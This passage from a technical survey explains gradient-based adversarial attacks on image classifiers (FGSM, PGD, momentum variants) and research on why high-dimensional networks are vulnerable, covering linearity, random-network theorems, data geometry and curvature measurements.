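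If the gradient never changed sign in any pixel, an iterated attack would end at the same point as FGSM after many times the computation. So the benefit of iterating depends on how much the gradient turns. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measured this at every step of 20-step attacks on a small network, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the MNIST format. The measure was the cosine between successive gradients, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if it turns by a right angle.

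For a normally trained network, the cosine was moderate at first and then fell. The fall hardly affected the attack, because most images were already misclassified after the first step. At that step, the gradient turned most sharply on a network trained to resist attacks with ε = 0.2. Its average cosine was 0.198, an angle of about 79°, compared with 0.758 for a network trained with ε = 0.1. Durgule tested only one small architecture on one easy dataset, so the exact values may not carry over to larger networks. Still, the results suggest that one gradient can be enough to attack an undefended model but can be a poor guide for attacking a defended one.

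### Random starts

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is an older name from optimisation for taking gradient steps and returning to a permitted region after each. Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors in 2013 already worked this way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that the basic iterative method is PGD applied to the negative of the loss, and they changed the starting point. Their version begins at a random point within the budget:

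$$x_0=x+u,\quad u_i\sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon),\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x_t,y))\big).$$

The projection Π moves a point to the nearest permitted one. For an ℓ∞ budget, this is the same pixel-by-pixel clipping as before. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the normalised gradient, and the projection scales any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε.

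Starting from a random point moves the attack away from the original image, where the gradient may be misleading. This is called gradient masking when adversarial examples still exist nearby. A random start also allows restarts, in which the attacker runs PGD several times from different points and needs only one run to succeed. A faster variant takes one random step and then one gradient-sign step from the new point, so it computes only one gradient.

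PGD can stop at a local maximum far below the best one, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. For five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points. The final perturbations were at angles of nearly 90° to each other, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. This led them to conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

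The conjecture does not cover attacks that use other information, and Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. It also depends on PGD searching well. PGD can reach any point that FGSM can, so when it missed errors that a single step had found, as in de Alfaro's tests, the cause must have been its settings or the network's gradients.

Mądry and colleagues' experiments also contained more direct evidence against a linear picture of the loss. Some of the successful perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image. FGSM can never find such a perturbation, because the dot product of sign(g) with the gradient g is always positive unless the gradient is zero. As the budget grew, the perturbations became less and less correlated with that gradient.

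### Surviving one step

Robust accuracy concerns every perturbation within the budget, but FGSM tries only one. A network that gives the right answer at that point could still be wrong at many others within the budget. This may not matter much for an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues' normally trained MNIST network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3, so a stronger attack could hardly lower it further. It matters more when a network has been trained or designed to resist attacks, because the defence can protect only the point that FGSM tries.

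In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) met this on ImageNet. They trained one Inception v3 network in the usual way and another on a mixture of clean images and one-step attacks aimed at the least likely class. Accuracy at ε = 8 was as follows:

| Attack | Usual training | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
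| Basic iterative method, away from the true class | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Iterated steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The iterated attack cut the second network's accuracy to 3.0%, barely better than that of the network with no defence, although the second network had seemed almost fully robust under the one-step attack. Its robust accuracy at this budget was therefore at most 3%.

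The table also shows that iterating is not enough if the attack's goal is badly chosen. Many small steps away from the true class left the undefended network with 26.4% accuracy, about the same as one step towards the least likely class. The same number of small steps towards a target class reduced accuracy to almost zero. Kurakin and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is a reason to test a model with several attacks and count an image as safe only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

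Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7, a result that Mądry and colleagues criticise. The high accuracy reflects the weakness of the attack, which can be shown without an experiment. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and with ten equally common classes, no classifier can then get more than 10% of them right.

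The gap in accuracy between one-step and many-step attacks is smaller for networks trained on PGD examples, but it doesn't disappear. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3, 93.2% under one run of 40 PGD steps, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps each, which take 50 times as many gradients as the single run. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, their network kept 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. They found that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples. FGSM is a fair test only in that case, and checking whether it applies requires running PGD.

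### Where a single step does better

The more carefully an attack fits its perturbation to one network and one exact set of pixel values, the more easily a change in either can spoil it. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with an office printer. They printed attacked pictures, photographed the sheets with a phone under normal indoor lighting, cropped out each picture and gave it back to Inception v3. Each attack had its own 102 randomly chosen images, with ε = 16:

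| Attack | Accuracy on the digital images | Accuracy on the photographs | Successful attacks undone by photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterated steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Printing and photographing the images reverses the order of the attacks. The attack that fooled the network on 99% of the digital files became the least harmful, while FGSM lost almost none of its effect. The iterated attacks did even worse when the test used only images on which the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence. Photographing undid 60.0% of the basic iterative method's successes and 87.5% of the targeted method's, against 5.1% of FGSM's. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterated methods reach such high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel changes, which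 don't survive printing. With about 100 images per row, small differences between percentages mean little, but these are large. None of the attacks allowed for the camera, so the figures are weak evidence of what an attacker who planned for it could do.

An attacker who doesn't have the target network must attack a substitute. Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step examples fooled other networks somewhat less often than one-step examples did, so the attacker had to choose between a strong attack on the substitute and a perturbation more likely to work on the target.

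*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) offered a way round that choice. Its diagnosis was that the basic iterative method is greedy: it follows each new gradient wherever it leads and can get stuck in a poor local maximum. The momentum version keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) writes the update as

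$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(\theta,x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta,x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(m_{t+1})\}.$$

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm puts all the gradients on the same scale, so a step where the loss is steep doesn't dominate the total. The decay factor μ sets how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. With μ = 0, the method reduces to the basic iterative method. The 2017 paper sets α to ε/T for T steps, so the attack reaches the edge of the perturbation budget only if it never changes direction.

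Momentum steadies the path but delays the response to a real turn. In the two-pixel example above, with μ = 1, the second pixel would keep rising for one more step after its gradient changed sign. The hope is that many of the turns reflect quirks of the substitute network that the target doesn't share. According to Papernot and colleagues, a momentum attack computed against several models at once won both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference.

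Recent papers still use FGSM as a starting point for designing attacks. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) presents it as the basic gradient attack, repeats it to get the iterative method, and adds momentum to get later variants. One variant uses Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would move the image. For measuring robustness, Durgule describes FGSM as needing little compute but liable to underestimate the worst case, and uses 20 steps of PGD with three random starts. Yadav and colleagues also used an iterated attack in their 2026 tests of kernel machines.

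## How vulnerability grows with the number of inputs

Under Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, εmn, an attacker can change a linear score fifty times as much when the image has fifty times as many pixels, if the average absolute weight, m, stays the same. But the formula doesn't account for how the unaltered image's score changes as the number of inputs, n, grows.

### Enlarged digits

Tanay and Griffin objected that the attacker's change to the score, w·η, matters only relative to the clean score, w·x, which is also a sum of n terms. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image grows, w·x can grow in proportion to n, as w·η does, in which case their ratio stays constant.

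Tanay and Griffin tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by linear interpolation, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, and added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel at both sizes. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine, or SVM, which chooses the flat boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. They then moved every test digit along the weight vector by the same ℓ2 distance. The distance needed to get 99% of the digits mislabeled was 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones.

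The larger figure doesn't mean that the large digits were safer, because the ℓ2 norm of a given change in every pixel grows with √n, a factor of 7.1 here. Dividing each distance by √n gives a root-mean-square change of 0.164 per pixel for the small digits and 0.155 for the large ones. The perturbations looked equally strong at both sizes, and so did the patterns in the two weight vectors. Tanay and Griffin concluded that higher-dimensional problems are not necessarily more prone to adversarial examples.

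The test refutes the claim that extra inputs always make a linear classifier easier to fool. But it covers only one easy task and one kind of linear model, and SVMs are trained very differently from deep networks.

### The square-root law

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues agreed that vulnerability grows with the number of inputs but corrected the rate. Goodfellow and colleagues had treated the average weight m as a constant, but in a neural network m depends on the number of inputs, which most later papers call d.

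The reason lies in how people choose the starting weights. A neuron adds up one product per input, so with weights of a fixed size its output would get larger as the number of inputs grew, and the signal would swell from layer to layer. To prevent this, the usual methods draw each weight at random with mean zero and a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs. If the variance is 1/d, a typical weight is about 1/√d. For normally distributed weights, the average absolute value is √(2/π)/√d, or about 0.8/√d, and the most an ℓ∞ attack can change the neuron's output is

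$$\varepsilon\|w\|_1\approx 0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

With the common budget of ε = 8/255, the attack changes the output by about 0.7 for a neuron that reads an MNIST digit (d = 784) and 9.7 for one that reads an ImageNet crop (d = 150,528). The crop has 192 times as many inputs, but the effect is only 14 times as large. The clean output doesn't grow with the number of inputs, because its standard deviation equals the root-mean-square pixel value, which is at most 1 for pixels between 0 and 1. So the attack can easily reverse the sign of almost any output for the ImageNet crop, but not for the MNIST digit.

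The same rate holds for deep networks at the start of training. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths that lead from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU along it is off. For ReLU networks, the usual variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, and about half the ReLUs are on, so each layer multiplies the expected square of a path's contribution by 1 over the number of inputs. The contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so their expected squares simply add up. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of widths d₁ to d_L, this gives

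$$\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]=(d_1 d_2\cdots d_L)\times\frac{1}{d\,d_1 d_2\cdots d_L}=\frac1d .$$

The first factor is the number of paths. The hidden widths cancel, leaving a typical derivative of 1/√d per pixel, the same as for the single neuron. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a wide class of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Their theorems do not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

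The law doesn't depend on the attacker's norm either, as long as the budget allows the same change per pixel at every image size. For an ℓ2 attack, that means a budget of ε√d. The gradient's ℓ2 norm doesn't change with d, so its product with the budget again grows as √d. Vulnerability would stop growing only if the derivatives shrank at least as fast as 1/d.

Starting with smaller weights would reduce the gradient, but it would also make the signal fade as it passes through a deep network, and training would fail. Average pooling is a partial solution. It replaces a block of values with their mean, so its weights are fixed at 1 divided by the number of values in the block, which is smaller than the usual random weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks with each of three ways of shrinking the image between layers. The networks with average pooling were harder to fool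 than the others and almost as accurate, but they were still more vulnerable than the theory predicted. After training, their gradients were ten times as large as at the start.

### Trained networks at different sizes

The theorems describe networks with random weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels. They trained a separate convolutional network for each size, spreading out each filter's weights so that the filter covered a similar part of the picture at every size. All the networks had the same number of parameters. They then attacked the test images using PGD with a random start and a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range.

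Accuracy on clean images was the same at all four sizes, but vulnerability rose with size. The average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grew in proportion to √d, as it does before training. Training on PGD examples slowed this growth, and strong enough PGD training eliminated it, but by then accuracy on clean images had begun to fall.

A budget of 0.08% is about a fifth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so the experiment shows how steep the loss is very close to each image. The growth rate may not carry over to budgets forty times as large, such as 8/255. It would do so only if the networks' response stayed nearly linear over that distance.

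Copying pixels also adds no new detail, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with real high-resolution pictures. They grouped similar ImageNet classes into twelve larger ones, giving about 80,000 images of 256 × 256 pixels, and shrank these to make the smaller versions. Vulnerability depended on image size in essentially the same way as before. Unlike in the earlier experiment, PGD training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the shrunken ones, so the extra detail helped networks trained to resist attacks.

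### When the terms cancel

Both papers enlarged images, but they got opposite results because the results depend on whether the terms of w·x add up or cancel. The smallest change per pixel that brings a linear score to zero is |w·x|/‖w‖₁. Doubling all the weights leaves this ratio unchanged, so large weights alone don't make a linear classifier easy to fool. The ratio is small only if the positive and negative terms of w·x nearly cancel.

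Suppose mid-grey counts as zero, every pixel is 0.5 above or below it, and all the weights have the same absolute value. If the weight and the pixel have the same sign in 60% of positions, the weighted sum is a fifth of its maximum, and the attacker must change each pixel by 0.1 to bring it to zero, however large the image is. If the signs match only by chance, the sum is typically about 1/√d of its maximum, where d is the number of inputs, and the attacker needs a change of about 0.5/√d. That is 0.018 for an MNIST-sized image and 0.0013 for an ImageNet crop, where it is a third of one step on the 255-step pixel scale.

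Tanay and Griffin's SVMs belong to the first case. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so training on enlarged digits gives an enlarged version of the same template, and its terms still add up. A newly initialised neuron belongs to the second case because its weights are unrelated to any image.

A trained neuron may combine the two, with weights that are the sum of a template and a random part left over from the start of training. Suppose the template's weights are 4/d in absolute value, with signs that match the image at every pixel, and the random weights have variance 1/d. The template contributes 2 to the clean score at any size, and the random part typically adds or subtracts about 0.5. With the template alone, an attack with ε = 8/255 would lower the score by only 0.13. With the random part included, the attack lowers it by about 0.7 at d = 784, which is usually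 too little to change the answer, and by 9.7 at d = 150,528. The random part hardly affects the clean score, but it accounts for almost all of the vulnerability at the larger size.

One neuron is only an illustration, but part of the evidence from trained networks fits it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients on the training images shrank during training and stopped depending on image size, even without PGD training. On test images, gradients were still proportional to √d. The researchers suggest that networks tend to return to their initial gradient properties away from the training images. However, gradients on the test images also increased during training, so initialization can't be the whole explanation.

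### One step on a random network

The square-root law concerns the gradient at the image itself, and the loss could curve away from it before the attack gets far. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that this doesn't happen in networks with one hidden layer and random weights. Their network computes

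$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x)$$

and chooses between two classes by the sign of f(x). It has k hidden units. Each weight vector w_j has d independent normal entries of variance 1/d, each a_j is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and ψ is a smooth activation function. The input x has length √d, so its entries have a root-mean-square value of 1. The proof compares the output, the gradient and the curvature at x.

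The output is of order 1, meaning its typical size doesn't grow or shrink with d. Each w_j·x follows a standard normal distribution, so each term of the sum is of order 1. The terms have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is of order √k, and dividing by √k brings it back to order 1.

The gradient is

$$\nabla f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\,\psi'(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j .$$

Each w_j has a length of about 1 and points in a random direction. The sum of k such vectors has a length of order √k, so the gradient's length is also of order 1.

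The curvature along a unit vector u is the same kind of sum, with terms a_j ψ″(w_j·x)(w_j·u)². The product w_j·u is typically 1/√d, so its square is about 1/d, and the sum is of order 1/d for any direction chosen in advance. But the proof has to cover the worst direction, and approximating every direction in d dimensions takes exponentially many test directions in d. The largest of that many roughly normal values lies about √d standard deviations from the mean, so the worst curvature is about √d × 1/d = 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors. A similar argument extends this bound to the points around x, provided that k is less than exponential in d.

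For a perturbation δ, Taylor's theorem now gives

$$\left|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\right|\le\frac{C}{2\sqrt d}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 ,$$

where C covers the constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose that f(x) = 1, the gradient has length 1, C = 1 and d = 784. A step of length 2 against the gradient would take a perfectly linear function from 1 to −1. The curvature can alter the result by at most 4/(2 × 28), or about 0.07, so the output ends up between −1.07 and −0.93 and the predicted class changes. The input itself has length 28. As d grows, a step of the same length is a smaller and smaller fraction of the input, and the error from curvature shrinks too.

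ReLU networks need a different proof because a ReLU has no second derivative at its switching point. Bubeck and colleagues instead counted how many units a perturbation can switch on or off. A perturbation of length R switches any given unit with probability about R/√d, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so a short step switches very few units. They add that the attacker could use the same direction, Σ a_j w_j, for every input to a ReLU network.

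They also ran experiments with random inputs and up to six hidden layers, and searched along the gradient for a sign change. With one hidden layer, the step succeeded for all 10,000 combinations of network and input once d and k were both above 50. The deeper networks needed larger d and k to reach 100%. The average step size and gradient length stayed roughly constant as d and k changed.

Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 linearity hypothesis. The proof shows that linearity causes the sign to flip in these random networks. But the weights and the input are independent, so the terms of the score cancel almost completely, and this is the case that favours the attacker most. A random network also hasn't learned any labels, so "adversarial" here means only that a small step reverses its output.

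### Other random networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Their proof required each layer to be much narrower than the one before it, but they conjectured that the result would hold without this condition. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved it for a much wider range of deep networks by dividing the network at its narrowest layers, where the proof has to check far fewer directions. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu then removed the upper limit on width. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input.

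These theorems apply to fully connected networks, whereas image classifiers are often convolutional. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers convolutional networks with an argument that doesn't use linearity. At each position, the input to a convolutional layer is a list of numbers called channels, such as the three colour values of a pixel. Daniely rotates all these lists in the same way. A rotation doesn't change the probability distribution of random first-layer weights, so the original input is statistically no different from a randomly rotated version of it. Some rotations make the output positive and others make it negative. When there are many channels, almost every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign, so the original input probably is too. This proves that an adversarial example exists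 but doesn't show how to find it.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step succeeds with probability at least 95%.

| Theorem | Random networks covered | Main restrictions | How to find the adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; each layer much narrower than the last | Many small gradient steps |
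| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth or ReLU | Width less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat greater than d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; no exponential gap between layer widths | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any activation | No upper limit on width | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional, ReLU | Fixed depth; many channels | No method given |
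| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activations | Fixed depth; many channels, whose number can't grow much between layers | One gradient step |

The restriction on depth is partly unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the depth of a random ReLU network grows as a suitable power of d, the network computes almost the same output for every input, so no small perturbation can change its answer.

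The conditions on channels matter more for image classifiers. A colour photograph has only three channels, which makes the bound in Daniely's theorem longer than the input. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem requires the number of input channels to be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions, and doesn't allow the number of channels to increase much from one layer to the next. The convolutional networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained go from three channels to 64 in the first layer. So neither theorem directly covers a typical image classifier, even before training.

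Bartlett and colleagues say it is an open question whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of random ones. Separate theorems cover some trained two-layer networks.

### Blaming the data

In another group of arguments, adversarial examples come from the geometry of the data, regardless of the classifier. These arguments rest on the concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that occupies a substantial share of the space.

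Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied this by training networks on an artificial task: telling which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. They compared a network's error rate with the average distance from a point to the nearest error. Even when the error rate was below one in ten million, they found errors close to most points, including when they restricted the attack to the spheres.

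The geometry explains how so few errors can be near so many points. On a sphere of radius 1, a given share of errors is farthest from the other points when the errors form a single round cap. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers one ten-millionth of the sphere is on average only about 0.23 from a random point, while two random points are typically 1.4 apart. To increase that average distance to about 0.34, a classifier would have to reduce its error rate by another factor of ten million. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that for this dataset, the only way to make a classifier much more robust is to reduce its error rate.

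Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for data in the unit cube, where every image with pixel values between 0 and 1 lies. Let U be the highest value that the probability density of a class reaches, and suppose that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a point with a different answer, with a probability of at least

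$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is above 99%. The bound doesn't contain the number of pixels. For an ImageNet crop, an ℓ2 distance of 1 is a root-mean-square change of 0.0026 per pixel, less than one step on a 255-step pixel scale.

The theorem holds even for a perfect classifier, which makes it less alarming. A step that changes a perfect classifier's answer also changes the correct label, so it doesn't produce an adversarial example in the usual sense. For evenly spread data, the theorem means that the classes lie very close together. Photographs are different because a person still sees the same class when an attack succeeds.

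Real images are also far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The images of one class therefore occupy a tiny part of the cube, and U is enormous. If each pixel could take only half of its range once the others were known, U would be at least 2 to the power d, and the bound would guarantee nothing for root-mean-square changes below about 0.47 per pixel. A change that large could turn most pictures almost uniformly grey. Real pixels are usually much easier to predict than this, which weakens the guarantee further.

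Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) raised a related objection in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*. Natural images are not random points in the region that a classifier assigns to their class. If they all lie near the region's centre, far from any boundary, the argument doesn't apply to them.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argued that higher resolution should make images easier to classify, so the growing vulnerability must come from the classifiers. Their enlarged CIFAR-10 images are good evidence for this, because copying each pixel into a block doesn't bring the classes closer together. A network could average each block and classify the original small image, and an ℓ∞ attack on the large image would then be no more effective than one on the small image. Classifiers whose vulnerability doesn't grow with image size are therefore possible, but ordinary training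 didn't produce them.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on real photographs in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and measured how widely each class was spread at each size. The share of the image space that each class occupied fell exponentially as the resolution increased. The concentration theorems assume the opposite, so the bound by Shafahi and colleagues is useless for these images.

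The images still became easier to attack as their resolution rose. Across several architectures, including some designed for robustness, the smallest perturbation that achieved a given success rate fell steadily. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only a little more distortion than causing any error, and this difference also shrank at higher resolutions.

These measurements are evidence against the concentration theorems as an explanation for vulnerability on real images, but they don't rule out that the data contribute to it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that tightly confined classes do not guarantee a robust classifier, since the classes must also be far enough apart. They leave open whether vulnerability grows because of the networks' architecture or because of an interaction between high-dimensional geometry and the data.

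## How linear networks are along the attack direction

The theorems on random networks don't cover how a trained network behaves between an image and its adversarial version. Goodfellow and colleagues examined one case, a normally trained maxout network and a handwritten 4 from MNIST. They moved the image different distances forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten class scores against ε. Each score looked like a few straight segments joined together. Once ε was large enough, the network misclassified the image over a wide range of values, and the scores became more and more extreme.

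The plot is good evidence against isolated pockets of adversarial examples, because the errors filled a continuous stretch of the line, but it is weaker evidence for linearity. Maxout units are made of linear pieces, so the scores would be piecewise linear along any line. How close they are to linear depends on how many pieces there are and how much the slope changes between them. The plot also extends to values of ε at which the image no longer resembles a digit, and on that scale small bends close to the original image would be hard to see.

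### Counting the pieces

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows how to locate exactly every bend in a ReLU network's output along a straight line between two images. Along such a line, the input to each first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. If the input is *a* at the first image and *b* at the second, with opposite signs, it crosses zero a fraction *a*/(*a* − *b*) of the way along.

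Suppose the input to one unit goes from −1 to 2 and the input to another goes from 4 to −2. The first unit switches on a third of the way along the line and the second switches off at two thirds. Both outputs change linearly within each of the three resulting pieces, so the same calculation can be repeated on each piece for the next layer. If a second-layer unit receives the first output minus the second, its input is −4 at the start, −2 at one third, 1 at two thirds and 2 at the end. It switches on five ninths of the way along, so the line now has four pieces. The number of pieces could grow very quickly with depth, but most units never switch on or off along a given line. The method often took only seconds on networks with over 60,000 units.

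Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces of a network's function along lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified. They expected a single piece if the linear explanation was right, but the lines crossed many. They also divided the number of pieces per unit of distance by the number in a random direction. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36, so the attack direction usually had more pieces. The lower quartile was 0.99, so about a quarter of the lines had no more pieces than a random direction over the same distance. The median was 1.22 for networks trained on PGD examples and 0.98 for networks trained with DiffAI, a method based on provable bounds on the network's output.

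A network could bend many times along the line and still be nearly linear if its slope hardly changed at each bend. To check this, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every piece of the line, giving longer pieces more weight. The average error was over 250%, and they concluded that their results falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation. They also found that networks trained with PGD or DiffAI had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance than normally trained ones.

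### What the fast gradient sign method needs

The linear explanation doesn't require an image and its adversarial version to lie on the same linear piece. Goodfellow and colleagues described their own plot as piecewise linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that a reasonably constant gradient would be enough. But even that is more than FGSM needs. The total rise in the loss along a perturbation η is

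$$J(x+\eta)-J(x)=\int_0^1 \eta\cdot\nabla_x J(x+t\eta)\,dt .$$

Only the slope along η enters this formula. The gradient can change a great deal in other directions without affecting the result.

Linearity could therefore mean that the network's output has no bends along the line, that the gradient vector stays constant, or that the slope along the line keeps its sign and rough size. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements refute the first two claims for the networks they tested. FGSM relies only on the third, which they didn't measure separately.

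The loss can keep rising linearly along the attack direction even when the gradient changes a lot. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the gradient of the loss is 1 at every pixel. FGSM raises every pixel, and the slope in that direction is 100. Further along, suppose the gradient has become 3.5 at half the pixels and −1.5 at the other half. The difference between the two gradients is 2.5 times as long as the original gradient, an error of 250%. The slope along the attack direction is 50 × 3.5 − 50 × 1.5, which is still 100, so the loss keeps rising as the linear approximation predicts. An attacker who recomputed the gradient and followed its new signs would get a slope of 250. FGSM can therefore work well on a strongly nonlinear network while an iterated attack works much better.

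The numbers in this example are chosen so that the changes cancel along the attack direction, which might not happen in a real network. Sotoudeh and Thakur selected only lines that ended in a misclassified image, so the changes can't have cancelled the attack there, but their results don't tell us how often FGSM fails because of bends. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) defines a measure closer to what FGSM depends on. The measure tracks the true class's score along the FGSM direction, up to twice the ε that fools the network, and combines the squared departures from linear behaviour into one number.

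### Predicting damage from the gradient

If the slope stays about the same, the gradient at the original image should predict how much damage an attack does. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training many convolutional networks with the same architecture but different defences. They trained some on one-step adversarial examples, some on seven-step PGD examples, and some with a direct penalty on the size of the input gradient, then attacked all of them with PGD.

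Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of a network's gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable it was, regardless of how it was trained. Networks trained on one-step attacks also had nearly the same balance of accuracy and vulnerability as those trained on PGD examples. They concluded that large gradients are the main cause of adversarial examples.

Their budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, roughly a sixth of the common 8/255. Almost any function looks straighter over a shorter distance, so the result does not conflict with the many bends that Sotoudeh and Thakur counted. The result also compares averages across networks, and a network with steeper slopes may have more curvature too. In that case, the gradient would predict vulnerability without being its only cause.

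### How much the loss curves

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured curvature at larger budgets. They used the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the scores are zero everywhere except at the bends, where they don't exist, so an exact Hessian misses the bends entirely. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compared the gradients at two points a short distance h apart:

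$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla_x J(x+hz)-\nabla_x J(x)}{h}.$$

This captures the combined effect of any bends between the points.

They applied it to a ResNet-18, a common residual network, before and after some extra training on adversarial examples. For CIFAR-10 images, a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large at first, and the extra training reduced them sharply. The accuracy of the same networks at ε = 4/255 shows what this meant for an attacker:

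| Attack | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool (repeated linear approximations) | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM, which uses a single gradient, fooled the original network on more than half of the images. Another 38% of the images resisted FGSM, but PGD found adversarial examples for nearly all of them. A linear approximation at the original image therefore explains much of an ordinary network's vulnerability at this budget but leaves a substantial part unexplained. After the extra training, FGSM did almost as well as 20 steps of PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called this somewhat paradoxical, because the network was more robust but an attacker could find its remaining weaknesses with less computation.

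The loss also curves most in roughly the direction of its gradient, which attackers use. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. This fits the finding that FGSM lines usually cross more pieces than random lines do.

### Why robust networks are more linear

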